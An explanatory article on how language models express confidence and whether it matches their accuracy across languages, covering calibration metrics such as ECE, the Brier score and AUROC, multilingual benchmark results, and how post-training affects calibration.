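# How language models express confidence across languages, and whether it matches their accuracy

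## What makes a model's modesty accurate?

Language models are computer programs that learn from large collections of text to predict which words come next, and people use them to get answers in dozens of languages. A model often indicates how confident it is by giving a percentage, using a phrase such as "I think", or refusing to answer. Calibration is agreement between that confidence and the model's accuracy. When a calibrated model gives answers at 80% confidence, about 80% of them are right. *Shared Doubt* (Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov, 2026) points out that most research on calibration has dealt with English. A model that is calibrated in English may not be calibrated in another language.

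Suppose someone asks a model in English which country Plovdiv is in, and it correctly replies that the city is certainly in Bulgaria. Someone else asks the same question in Swahili, and the model replies, with the Swahili word for "certainly", that Plovdiv is in Romania. Both replies express the same confidence, so neither reader can tell from the reply whether to rely on it.

The example is invented, but models do behave this way, and they are not always more accurate in English. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (Aggarwal, Tanmay et al., 2025) describes several models that correctly answered "Saudi Arabia" when asked in Arabic where Rashed Al Shashai comes from, but answered incorrectly in English, Hindi and Swahili. A model can store a fact in a form that is in principle accessible from many languages, yet fail to retrieve it when asked in some of them. *Knowledge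 Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) reports that this happens more with rare facts than with common ones such as the capital of France.

A model's modesty is accurate when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, regardless of how much it knows. A model that answers 40 questions in 100 correctly and claims 40% confidence in each answer is calibrated, though it knows little. If a model answers 95 correctly but claims only 60% confidence, it is too modest, and a reader who trusts that figure would recheck or discard many good answers. If a model hedges more in Swahili than in English, the extra hedging is appropriate only if the model also makes more mistakes in Swahili, by roughly the margin the hedging suggests.

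### Four ways to observe confidence

Researchers judge a language model's confidence from its token probabilities, stated confidence, epistemic markers and abstention, because there is no single measure of it.

Token probabilities come from the way a model writes. It produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a raw score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

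$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

In a multiple-choice test these probabilities give a simple measure. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, take the probability of whichever option the model ranks highest, so a model that gives option B a probability of 0.7 and three other options 0.1 each has 70% confidence in B. Free answers are harder, because an answer may run over several tokens and the product of many probabilities shrinks as the answer gets longer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, correct for length with the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's $T$ tokens:

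$$c_{\text{token}} = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_T)^{1/T}$$

An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 gets a score of $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.4} = 0.6$. This score measures how expected the wording was, not the chance that the answer is true. So a model that splits its probability between two spellings of the same correct name will look less sure than it should.

Stated confidence, which papers often call verbalized confidence, is a number or grade that the model gives in its text. Kim and Kang, for example, prompt the model for its best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess is correct. The model generates this number as text, like the rest of its answer. *ConfTuner* (2025), which proposes a training method for stated confidence, explains that after the words "Confidence: ", the model has a probability for each of the tokens from 0 to 100 and outputs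 one of them. Whether that number is related to the chance of being right depends on what the model learned in training.

Most people never ask a model for a numerical confidence, so they see only its wording. An epistemic marker is a phrase that signals certainty or doubt, such as "definitely", "probably" or "I think". To compare markers with accuracy, a researcher must first put them on a scale. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, collected hedging expressions with confidence scores from human annotators and built a tool that converts a hedge into a score. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) takes its scale from a meta-analysis that gives the average probability people read into each of 35 common expressions, from "impossible" to "definite". *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) uses a coarser scale,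 sorting answers into three levels of assurance based on hedges the model added without being asked. These levels are enough to rank answers, but they do not supply the percentages that a calibration measure needs.

Abstention means declining to answer or saying "I don't know", and researchers have to choose how to count it. *SWORD* (2026), a test in which models judge statements in eight languages as true or false, counts "Unsure" replies separately from incorrect ones. If it lumped them together, a wrong guess and an admission of doubt would get the same result. Whether a test should reward abstaining over guessing matters a good deal for how models behave.

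These four kinds of evidence can disagree about the same answer. A model might write "Plovdiv is definitely in Romania" and put its confidence at 90% when asked, yet assign "Romania" a token probability of only 0.45. The fact that it answered rather than abstained also suggests confidence. A researcher who looked only at token probabilities would report that the model was unsure, while a reader would think it was certain.

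Even one measure of confidence can give different results depending on how researchers obtain it. Kim and Kang kept each answer, its stated confidence and its grade as right or wrong fixed, and measured the answer's token probability in three contexts: after the bare question, after the question with "Answer:" already at the start of the model's reply, and after the full prompt that had asked for a guess and a probability. The token probability changed with the context, and so did its comparison with stated confidence. A claim that a model "is overconfident" is therefore incomplete without the kind of confidence and how researchers obtained it. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reports that evaluations have mostly looked at hedging, stated confidence or abstention in isolation, so a finding about one can't be assumed to apply to the others.

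### Calibration and its error

The formal definition comes from work on classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write $\hat{Y}$ for the prediction, $Y$ for the truth and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence, and call a model perfectly calibrated when

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

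In words: among all predictions with confidence $p$, the share of correct ones is $p$. Nobody can check this exactly with a finite set of answers, because a continuous scale may put only one answer, or none, at any given value. Researchers group answers with similar confidence into bins, commonly ten of equal width, and compare average confidence with accuracy inside each bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the weighted average of the differences:

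$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers, $M$ the number of bins, $|B_m|$ the number of answers in bin $m$, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. Each bin is weighted by its share of the answers. Zero is the best possible value.

In each of the following invented examples, a model gives 100 answers with the same confidence, so there is only one bin and the ECE is the difference between that confidence and the percentage of correct answers.

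- At 80% confidence with 78 right, the gap is 2 points and the model is close to calibrated.
- At 80% confidence with 50 right, the model is overconfident by 30 points.
- At 50% confidence with 78 right, it is underconfident by 28 points.
- At 50% confidence with 50 right, the gap is zero and the model is perfectly calibrated.

ECE ignores whether confidence is above or below accuracy, so the overconfident model and the underconfident one get nearly the same score (30 and 28 points), even though a reader would want to correct for them in opposite directions. A study that reports only ECE therefore doesn't show whether its model was overconfident or underconfident.

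A model that gives every answer 50% confidence and is right half of the time has a perfect ECE, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to trust. Kyriakou and colleagues similarly point out that simple baselines that assign confidence without using the question can appear well calibrated on ECE while failing completely to separate right answers from wrong ones. Two other measures help to expose this failure.

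### The Brier score and AUROC

Meteorologists ran into this problem long before there were language models. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a way to grade rain forecasts at the United States Weather Bureau that would not tempt forecasters to write down something other than what they believed. In the form now usual for answers that are either right or wrong, the Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

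$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

where $c_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. A right answer at 80% adds $(0.8 - 1)^2 = 0.04$ to the sum, and a wrong answer at 80% adds $0.8^2 = 0.64$. The score in this form runs from 0 to 1. Brier's original version added up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so it ran from 0 to 2 and gave twice the present value.

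The score removes the temptation that worried Brier, and a little algebra shows why. If an answer has a true chance $p$ of being right and the model gives confidence $c$, the expected score is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = p(1-p) + (c-p)^2$$

The term $p(1-p)$ does not depend on $c$, and $(c-p)^2$ is smallest, at zero, when $c$ equals $p$. Overstating or understating confidence therefore makes the expected score worse, and statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. ECE is not a proper scoring rule, which is why the model that put 50% on everything could do so well on it.

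Brier's own illustration has ten forecasts over a period in which it rained three times. A forecaster with no skill who wrote down 30% every time would match the frequency of rain exactly and score 0.42 on the original scale. The actual forecasts, which went up before rain and down before dry weather, scored 0.19. Matching the frequencies is not enough, he wrote, since the most useful forecasts are generally those near 0% or 100%. (They still have to be right, of course.)

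A Brier score can be hard to interpret on its own because it combines calibration with the ability to tell cases apart. The underconfident model above and the calibrated model that is right half of the time both score 0.25, but for different reasons.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) isolates discrimination, meaning how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The curve plots how many right answers a given confidence threshold lets through against how many wrong ones, but the area has a plainer meaning, which Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained to radiologists. Their question was how often a reader of scans would rate a randomly chosen abnormal image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. For language models, the question becomes how often a randomly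 chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. With $R$ for the set of right answers, $W$ for the wrong ones, and $n_R$ and $n_W$ for their numbers,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_R\, n_W}\sum_{i \in R}\sum_{j \in W} S(c_i, c_j)$$

where $S$ is 1 if the right answer has the higher confidence, ½ if the two are equal, and 0 if the wrong answer has the higher confidence. A model with the same confidence everywhere produces nothing but ties and scores 50%, the same as guessing. A perfect ranking scores 100%.

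AUROC depends only on how answers rank by confidence, so it suits epistemic markers well. The scans in Hanley and McNeil's example were graded in words, from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal", and nobody had to decide what percentage "probably" stands for. But if a model halves its confidence in every answer, its AUROC stays the same, however far its percentages are from its actual accuracy.

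The table applies the three measures to the four cases and adds two in which confidence varies from answer to answer.

| Confidence | Right out of 100 | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on all | 78 | 2 points | 0.172 | 50% |
| 80% on all | 50 | 30 points | 0.340 | 50% |
| 50% on all | 78 | 28 points | 0.250 | 50% |
| 50% on all | 50 | 0 points | 0.250 | 50% |
| 90% on 50 answers (45 right), 10% on the other 50 (5 right) | 50 | 0 points | 0.090 | 90% |
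| 95% on the 50 right answers, 85% on the 50 wrong ones | 50 | 45 points | 0.363 | 100% |

The models in the fourth and fifth rows are equally accurate and equally well calibrated, but only the fifth model's confidence can help a reader decide which answers to keep (those at 90%) and which to look up. The model in the sixth row ranks its answers perfectly, but every answer it labels "85%" is wrong, which would mislead anyone who took that label literally. A reader could fix this by setting a threshold at 90%, but only if they already knew about the problem.

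None of these measures applies directly to an abstention, which is neither right nor wrong. If a model declines 40 of 100 questions and gets 48 of the other 60 right, with 80% confidence in each answer, its ECE is zero, even though it answered fewer than half of the 100 questions correctly. An evaluation therefore has to report the abstention rate alongside the other figures.

### When the language changes

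Researchers classify languages by how much training text is available, not by how many people speak them. English is a high-resource language and Swahili a low-resource one, but the boundaries vary between studies. Aggarwal and colleagues put English, Chinese, French and Japanese in the high group; Hindi, Russian, Arabic and Greek in the middle; and Nepali, Ukrainian, Turkish, Swahili and Thai in the low group. Developers often keep their training data private, so Zhou and colleagues estimate a language's resources from its share of pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.

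After a model has learned from raw text, developers train it further on example answers and on human or automated ratings of its replies. This stage, called post-training, shapes how the model talks to users, including how sure it sounds. The examples may be mostly in English, so the model can carry the same tone into another language where it lacks the knowledge that justified that tone in English.

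The first two rows of the table could describe one model in two languages. It expresses 80% confidence in both, but gets 78% of answers right in English and only 50% in Swahili, so its ECE rises from 2 points to 30. The model becomes overconfident because its accuracy falls while its confidence stays the same. Accuracy tends to be lower outside English, so this could happen with any model that expresses confidence the same way in every language. Statisticians call this kind of change, in the share of right answers rather than in the model, prior shift.

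Expressing less confidence when answering in Swahili would help only up to a point. If the model cut its confidence to 30%, it would be underconfident by 20 points. If it cut its confidence to 50% on every answer, it would be calibrated, but in the useless way shown in the fourth row. To help Swahili users, it has to lower its confidence mainly on the answers it gets wrong.

Averaging over languages can hide miscalibration in each one. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to 100 English answers, of which 90 are right, and to 100 Swahili answers, of which 70 are right. Together, 160 of the 200 answers are right, which matches the 80% confidence and gives an ECE of zero. But the model is underconfident by 10 points in English and overconfident by 10 points in Swahili, so a pooled calibration figure for a multilingual model means little without a breakdown by language.

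## How well do models work outside English?

When a model's accuracy drops outside English, its confidence should drop by the same amount. That amount varies a lot. In tests from 2026, some models lost less than two points of accuracy between English and Yoruba, a language of Nigeria and Benin, while others lost more than twelve.

### What the tests measure

Most published figures are based on one English test, MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which has four-option multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, including mathematics, medicine and law. OpenAI had professional translators produce a multilingual version, MMMLU. *Section 6*, a set of notes on a report by Anthropic, describes MMMLU as covering the same subjects in 14 languages other than English. Global-MMLU, from the research group Cohere Labs, covers 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa. *mmPISA-bench*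 (Sapenov and Savelka, 2026) notes that part of Global-MMLU is machine-translated.

Belebele tests reading comprehension in 122 language variants. Models answer multiple-choice questions about passages from FLORES-200, a collection of translated text. The answers are in the passages, so a good score in Swahili doesn't show that a model can answer factual questions in Swahili from memory.

A translated question also keeps its original subject. A question about the United States Constitution translated into Swahili is still about American law, and a correct answer doesn't show whether the model knows how land registration works in Tanzania, which a Swahili speaker is more likely to ask about. Two other tests are meant to measure this kind of local knowledge. INCLUDE uses questions from regional academic and professional exams in 44 languages, and MILU, from the Indian research group AI4Bharat,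 tests culturally grounded knowledge in ten Indian languages and English.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (a system card is the report a company publishes with a new model) gives Mythos 5 an average of 93.2% on Global-MMLU, 92.9% on MILU and 90.5% on INCLUDE. The INCLUDE score may be lower because local knowledge is harder for models, but the tests differ in their languages and questions, so INCLUDE's exams may just be harder. Scores for different languages within INCLUDE are hard to compare for the same reason. If the Greek and Korean questions come from different exams, the difference between the two scores reflects both the model's ability in each language and the difficulty of each exam. Translated tests are still the better way to compare languages, within the subjects they cover, because they ask the same questions in each language.

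### Scores by language

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026) has the most detailed comparison across companies. Anthropic tested five models on Global-MMLU, including one from Google and one from OpenAI, and grouped the languages other than English into 15 high-resource, 14 mid-resource and 12 low-resource languages. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with gaps in percentage points.

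| Model | English | High-resource average | Mid-resource average | Low-resource average | Worst language | Gap to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 90.0 | 81.3 | Yoruba, 73.2 | 19.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.9 | 91.0 | 90.2 | 83.8 | Igbo, 76.7 | 16.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.9 | 92.2 | 91.6 | 85.5 | Igbo, 80.8 | 13.2 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 93.1 | 91.5 | 90.9 | 87.2 | Yoruba, 82.4 | 10.7 |
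| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 94.4 | 92.9 | 92.5 | 89.4 | Yoruba, 86.2 | 8.2 |

The five models' scores are within 1.5 points of each other in English but 8 points apart in the low-resource languages, so a model's English score is a poor guide to its score in a language like Igbo. Scores drop only two or three points from English to the mid-resource languages, which include Hindi, Vietnamese and Ukrainian. Some low-resource languages are not far behind either. Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.1% in Nepali and 87.0% in Swahili, though its five weakest languages were all African (Igbo, Chichewa, Yoruba, Shona and Somali).

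Anthropic has an interest in how its rivals' results look, but their models did better than its own on low-resource languages, so there is no sign that it tilted the comparison in its favor. The models did differ in how long they reasoned. On a sample of English questions, the median was 1,078 tokens for Gemini 3 Pro, 246 for Sonnet 4.6 and 127 for GPT-5.2 Pro. Longer reasoning can't fully explain a small gap between English and other languages, since GPT-5.2 Pro reasoned the least and still lost less than any Claude model.

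A single average doesn't show how a model does in its weakest languages. Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3% on MMMLU, close to its predecessor's 89.5%, but gained 2.5 points on the low-resource part of Global-MMLU.

Models don't always score highest in English. On MILU, all five models scored higher in Hindi than in English, by 0.3 to 1.3 points. Sonnet 4.6 got 92.8% in Hindi, 91.7% in English and 87.0% in Malayalam, its lowest score on the test. MILU focuses heavily on India, and Hindi text probably covers some of that material better than English text does.

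### What has changed since February

Later models have higher average scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports 94.0% for Fable 5.1 over the 42 languages of Global-MMLU, against 90.1% for Opus 4.6 in February. The cheaper Sonnet line improved much less, from 88.7% for Sonnet 4.6 to 89.0% for Sonnet 5. These averages can hide poor results in individual languages, because a language that scores 10 points below the rest lowers a 42-language average by only about a quarter of a point.

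Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, an undated guide for developers, has newer results by language. They include Claude Fable 5.2, which came out on 9 November 2026 according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The guide gives each Global-MMLU score as a percentage of the same model's English score:

| Model | Spanish | Hindi | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
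| Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 99.2% | 98.6% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0% | 98.5% | 97.2% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 98.1% | 96.6% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

These percentages are relative to each model's English accuracy, so the gap in points is $E(1-r)$, where $E$ is the English accuracy and $r$ is the relative score in the other language. The guide doesn't give $E$, but it can't be above 100%, so Fable 5.2 loses at most 1.5 points in Yoruba, Sonnet 5.5 at most 6.4 and Haiku 5.5 at most 13. On the same relative scale, the February figures for Sonnet 4.6 work out to 86.4% in Yoruba and 93.6% in Swahili. Sonnet 5.5's relative gap in Yoruba is therefore about half of Sonnet 4.6's, while that of Haiku 5.5, the cheapest of the four new models, is roughly the same as Sonnet 4.6's.

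The evidence for Fable 5.2's near-parity with English is limited in two ways. The guide lists 15 of the 42 languages, including only one of Sonnet 4.6's five weakest, Yoruba. Sonnet 4.6 did worse in Igbo and Chichewa, which the guide leaves out, so the newer models may have larger gaps than it shows. Anthropic also excluded questions that went unanswered or that its safety filters blocked. These made up to 1.7% of the questions for any score, which is as large as Fable 5.2's gap.

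If Sonnet 4.6 were calibrated in English and kept the same confidence in Igbo, it would be overconfident by 16 points. Under the same assumptions, Fable 5.2 would be overconfident by at most 1.5 points in Yoruba, too little for most readers to notice. The harm from keeping the same confidence across languages therefore depends on the model, so anyone measuring confidence outside English also has to measure accuracy on the same model and questions.

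Scores also have to come from the same settings to be comparable. The Claude scores for 2026 models come from the setting with the most reasoning, and many people use faster settings. In the February tests, Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.6 scored about 7 points lower on Global-MMLU with its reasoning switched off. That drop is for the test as a whole, so it could be larger or smaller in the low-resource languages.

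### Reasoning questions in 43 languages

Sapenov and Savelka tested reasoning, whereas MMLU mostly tests knowledge. They chose 11 mathematics and 14 reading questions from PISA, the international study of 15-year-old students, all with official human translations in 43 languages, and asked the models each one five times. With a high level of reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 got 96.6% right on average and GPT-5.1 95.7%.

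Claude Opus 4.5 had perfect scores in seven languages, including English, Georgian and Turkish, and its worst score in Greek (88.0%). GPT-5.1 had a perfect score only in German, and its lowest score, 90.4%, came in Bulgarian, Greek and Spanish. These ranges of 12 and 9.6 points are large compared with the Global-MMLU figures, but the test has only 25 questions, so missing one question all five times lowers the score by 4 points. Claude's range is therefore equivalent to missing three questions every time. Most errors also fell on the nine hardest questions, so one awkward sentence in a hard Greek question could lower the score as much as a real weakness in Greek.

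GPT-5.1 scored lowest in Spanish, one of the best-resourced languages, which suggests that much of the variation is chance. With reasoning turned off, it scored higher in Hungarian (84.8%) than in English (76.8%). The study is better evidence that strong models can reason in many languages than for any ranking of those languages. It also includes no language from sub-Saharan Africa, where Anthropic found the largest gaps in knowledge.

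### Translation errors

A low score in Yoruba may mean that the model is weak in Yoruba, or that the Yoruba questions are bad. If a translator turns "mitosis" into the word for "meiosis", the model can answer the translated question correctly and still be marked wrong. A calibration study would then count its confidence as misplaced.

Sapenov and Savelka tested whether machine translation lowers accuracy by running the same PISA questions through Google Translate. Accuracy didn't fall. With reasoning set to high, Claude got 96.6% on the human translations and 97.4% on the machine ones, and GPT-5.1 got 95.7% and 96.1%. The researchers conclude that good machine translation may often be adequate for large tests of reasoning. They tested 43 languages, but machine translation is likely to be worse in languages with little available text, such as Igbo, which they didn't test.

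Judging by the newest Claude scores, bad translation probably explains only a small part of the 12.6 points that Sonnet 4.6 lost on the Yoruba questions in Global-MMLU. If a tenth of those questions made no sense, a model would have to guess on them, and one with 95% accuracy in English would lose about 7 points. Fable 5.2 loses at most 1.5. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a stronger model may be better at working out what a clumsy translation was meant to say. It may also have seen the questions before. Anthropic warns in the February card that tests available online can end up in a model's training data.

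### Knowing a fact in one language only

Some of the gap comes from facts that the model has learned but doesn't recall in every language. If nearly all the sentences stating a fact are in English, the model mainly learns which English words go together. A question in Igbo uses different words, and perhaps a different spelling of the name, so it may not produce the same answer. Models can also recall a fact in another language but not in English. For example, several models placed Rashed Al Shashai in Saudi Arabia when asked in Arabic but not when asked in English.

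Global-MMLU allows a rough estimate of how often this happens, because its questions are the same in every language. Let $b$ be the share of questions that Sonnet 4.6 answers correctly in English but not in Igbo, and $c$ the share it answers correctly in Igbo but not in English. Questions that it gets right in both languages, or wrong in both, don't affect the difference between the two scores, so

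$$b - c = 92.9\% - 76.7\% = 16.2\%$$

Sonnet 4.6 got only 7.1% of the questions wrong in English, so $c$ is between 0 and 7.1%, which puts $b$ between 16.2% and 23.3%. The model therefore answered roughly one question in five or six correctly in English but not in Igbo. (This estimate ignores the few replies that Anthropic discarded for invalid formatting.) In some of these cases, the model will have misread the question rather than lacked the fact. Chance variation between runs adds about equally to $b$ and $c$, so it can't explain the difference between them.

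Multiple choice also makes the loss look smaller than it is, because a model that has no idea still gets one question in four right by guessing. On the crude assumption that a model either knows the answer or picks one of the four options at random, its accuracy $a$ depends on the share $k$ that it knows:

$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{4}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{a - 0.25}{0.75}$$

For Sonnet 4.6 this gives 90.5% in English and 68.9% in Igbo, a difference of almost 22 points. These figures are rough, because models can often rule out an option or two. But most people ask questions without supplying four possible answers, so a model that lowered its confidence in Igbo by only the 16 points the test scores suggest could still be overconfident.

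A model can score the same in two languages and still give different answers. If it gets 94% right in both Spanish and English, it may miss the same 6 questions in 100 in both languages, or a different 6 in each, which would make it inconsistent on 12. Fable 5.2's small score gaps are compatible with either possibility.

### The language of the reply and of the reasoning

Claude typically replies in the language of the user's message, and the quality of its output varies by language, as Anthropic states in the September card. Claude sometimes replies in the wrong language. In its guide, Anthropic advises developers to name the language in the system prompt (the instructions a developer gives the model before the conversation starts) rather than rely on the model to infer it. The guide doesn't report how often Claude replies in the wrong language. Even an accurate reply can mislead in this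 case, because someone who reads English poorly may understand the answer but miss the "probably" in front of it.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they don't necessarily do this in the user's language. Sapenov and Savelka give three examples from Claude, each with two runs of an identical prompt:

- On a Kazakh question about whether it is safe to give aspirin to a chicken, Claude reasoned mostly in Russian in one run and in Kazakh in the other.
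- On another Kazakh question, about a professor's fieldwork, it translated the key sentence into English and reasoned in English in one run. In the other it used Kazakh throughout.
- On an Icelandic question about a table of figures for several countries, it used English once and Icelandic once.

Both runs in each pair reached the same answer. These are selected cases, so they show that the language of reasoning can change by chance but not how often it does. Sapenov and Savelka noticed the Russian only because one of them reads both Russian and Kazakh, and similar switches in other languages could easily go unnoticed.

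Reasoning in another language adds a step that can go wrong. If the model mistranslates the question into English, it may reason correctly about the wrong question and answer confidently. Making it reason in the user's language may not help, though. Sapenov and Savelka cite 2025 work by Jirui Qi and colleagues, who found that controlling the language of a model's reasoning lowers accuracy.

Language also affects the length of the reasoning. Claude used about twice as many output tokens in Thai as in English on the PISA questions, partly because its tokenizer splits Thai text into smaller pieces. The Thai answers cost 2.2 times as much as the English ones and were 5.1 points less accurate, so longer reasoning in Thai doesn't mean the answer is more reliable.

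Even when the reply is in the right language, its style can depend on that language. In *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models*, Baluta (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same 12 prompts in six European languages, three times each. The French replies were about 30% longer than the German ones. One prompt contained an ambiguous reference. In German, Claude declined to choose a meaning in all three runs, while in Spanish it chose one without mentioning the ambiguity, so readers couldn't tell from the reply that the meaning was uncertain. The study was small, had a single assessor, and didn't measure factual accuracy.

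## In English, does stated confidence follow accuracy?

Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, can get worse outside English only if it was reasonably good in English, where it varies a great deal. Researchers have measured calibration errors in English from about 2 points to almost 90. Hard questions account for much of that range, but post-training and the way researchers ask for confidence also matter.

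### Models without post-training

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models of four sizes, from 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Most of their tests used models without post-training. They showed each model a question with lettered options and read the probability it gave to each letter. On BIG Bench, a large collection of test tasks, the largest model's probabilities were close to its accuracy. Calibration improved with model size, and improved further when the prompt included a few solved examples.

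When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last answer option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got much worse, and the largest model chose the new option too rarely even after seeing examples. A model can do well on an ordinary multiple-choice question by comparing the options, but with "none of the above" it has to judge whether each option is true, which is closer to answering a question asked without options.

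The researchers tested that kind of judgment directly by having a model write an answer, then showing it the answer and asking whether it was true or false. They called the probability the model gave to "True" P(True). Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually near 50%. With 20 examples, it was fairly well calibrated, and answers with a P(True) above 50% were right much more often than the model's answers in general. Showing the model five of its own answers to the same question also helped, probably because they reveal how much its answers vary. This worked better for short answers than for computer code or long solutions to math problems.

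They also trained models to estimate, before answering a question, the probability of getting it right, called P(IK) for "I know". A model answered each trivia question 30 times. If 20 of the answers were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know", so the model learned to predict about 67%. On new trivia questions, P(IK) was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 86%.

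The model trained only on trivia predicted its accuracy less well on other kinds of question, with an AUROC of 69% on programming tasks and 61% on LAMBADA, a story-completion test. Its Brier score on LAMBADA was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by giving every question a 50% probability, because it gave low probabilities even to questions it could answer. After training on all of these tasks, its AUROC rose to 88% on programming and 85% on LAMBADA. A model can therefore learn to predict its own accuracy on one kind of question and do much worse on another, even in the same language.

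### What post-training does to token probabilities

Kadavath and colleagues also ran a quick test of models after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of post-training that rewards replies people rate highly. The token probabilities of these models looked badly miscalibrated. A single correction largely fixed this on three different tests. It divides every raw score $z_i$ by a number $T$, called the temperature, before the softmax step:

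$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities closer together without changing their order, so the model still picks the same answer. The researchers used $T = 2.5$, which turns a confidence of 99% into 86% when there are two options. RLHF had exaggerated the models' confidence, but that confidence still contained information about how likely their answers were to be correct.

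Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, cite OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 as another source of concern that RLHF harms calibration. They found that RLHF generally made the token probabilities of Meta's Llama-70B less well calibrated. They attribute this to RLHF rewarding a model for concentrating its probability on the answer people prefer, not for matching how often each answer is right.

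GPT-4's token probabilities could still be accurate. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, a 2023 study, tested the model on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its chosen option a probability of about 96%, it was right 93% of the time. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability.

More recent comparisons disagree about the effect of post-training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of Mistral-7B. The original model and a version trained further on example answers were better calibrated than a version that had also gone through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to favor the better one. Unlike DPO, the first two kinds of training use a proper loss, which, like the Brier score, is lowest when the model's probabilities match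 the true frequencies. But *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that post-trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 models had lower ECE and higher AUROC than the base versions, at every size and with all three ways of measuring confidence.

Post-training therefore doesn't always harm calibration, and the effect probably depends on the method. When it does harm calibration, much of the damage seems reversible. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025), a correction based on a much smaller model without post-training reduced GPT-4o's ECE from 21.2 points to 7.0.

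### Asking for a number

Most people can't see token probabilities, but they can ask a model how sure it is. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) was an early attempt to train a model to state its confidence. The training examples were arithmetic problems, each with an answer and a percentage confidence. In one, 57,368 is correctly rounded to 57,400 with a confidence of just 19%, because the percentages were estimated separately and didn't depend on whether that particular answer was right. Another version used words instead of percentages. Names such as "john" and "sam" worked very slightly better than labels from "lowest" to "highest", so the model was learning what each label meant from the examples rather than relying on the word's ordinary meaning.

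Two 2023 studies tested models without such training and seem to contradict each other. Tian and colleagues concluded that the stated confidence of post-trained models was often better calibrated than the models' underlying probabilities. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) concluded that models were highly overconfident when they stated their confidence as a number.

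Tian and colleagues tested five models on 1,000 trivia questions (TriviaQA), 1,000 science exam questions (SciQ) and 817 questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). Companies often didn't release token probabilities, so the researchers estimated them by asking each question ten times and calculating the share of responses that gave the most common answer. They compared that share with the numerical confidence the model stated when asked for one guess, and with the confidence it stated for its best guess when asked for four. The table shows GPT-4's ECE, multiplied by 100.

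| Questions | Share of ten answers | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 7.8 | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| SciQ | 21.9 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 44.5 | 35.0 | 19.8 |

Stated confidence was better in every row, but with one guess it was still far from accurate on two of the three tests. It also wasn't better for every model. On SciQ, Claude 1 had an ECE of 26.5 when it stated a number for one guess, compared with 21.6 for its share of ten answers.

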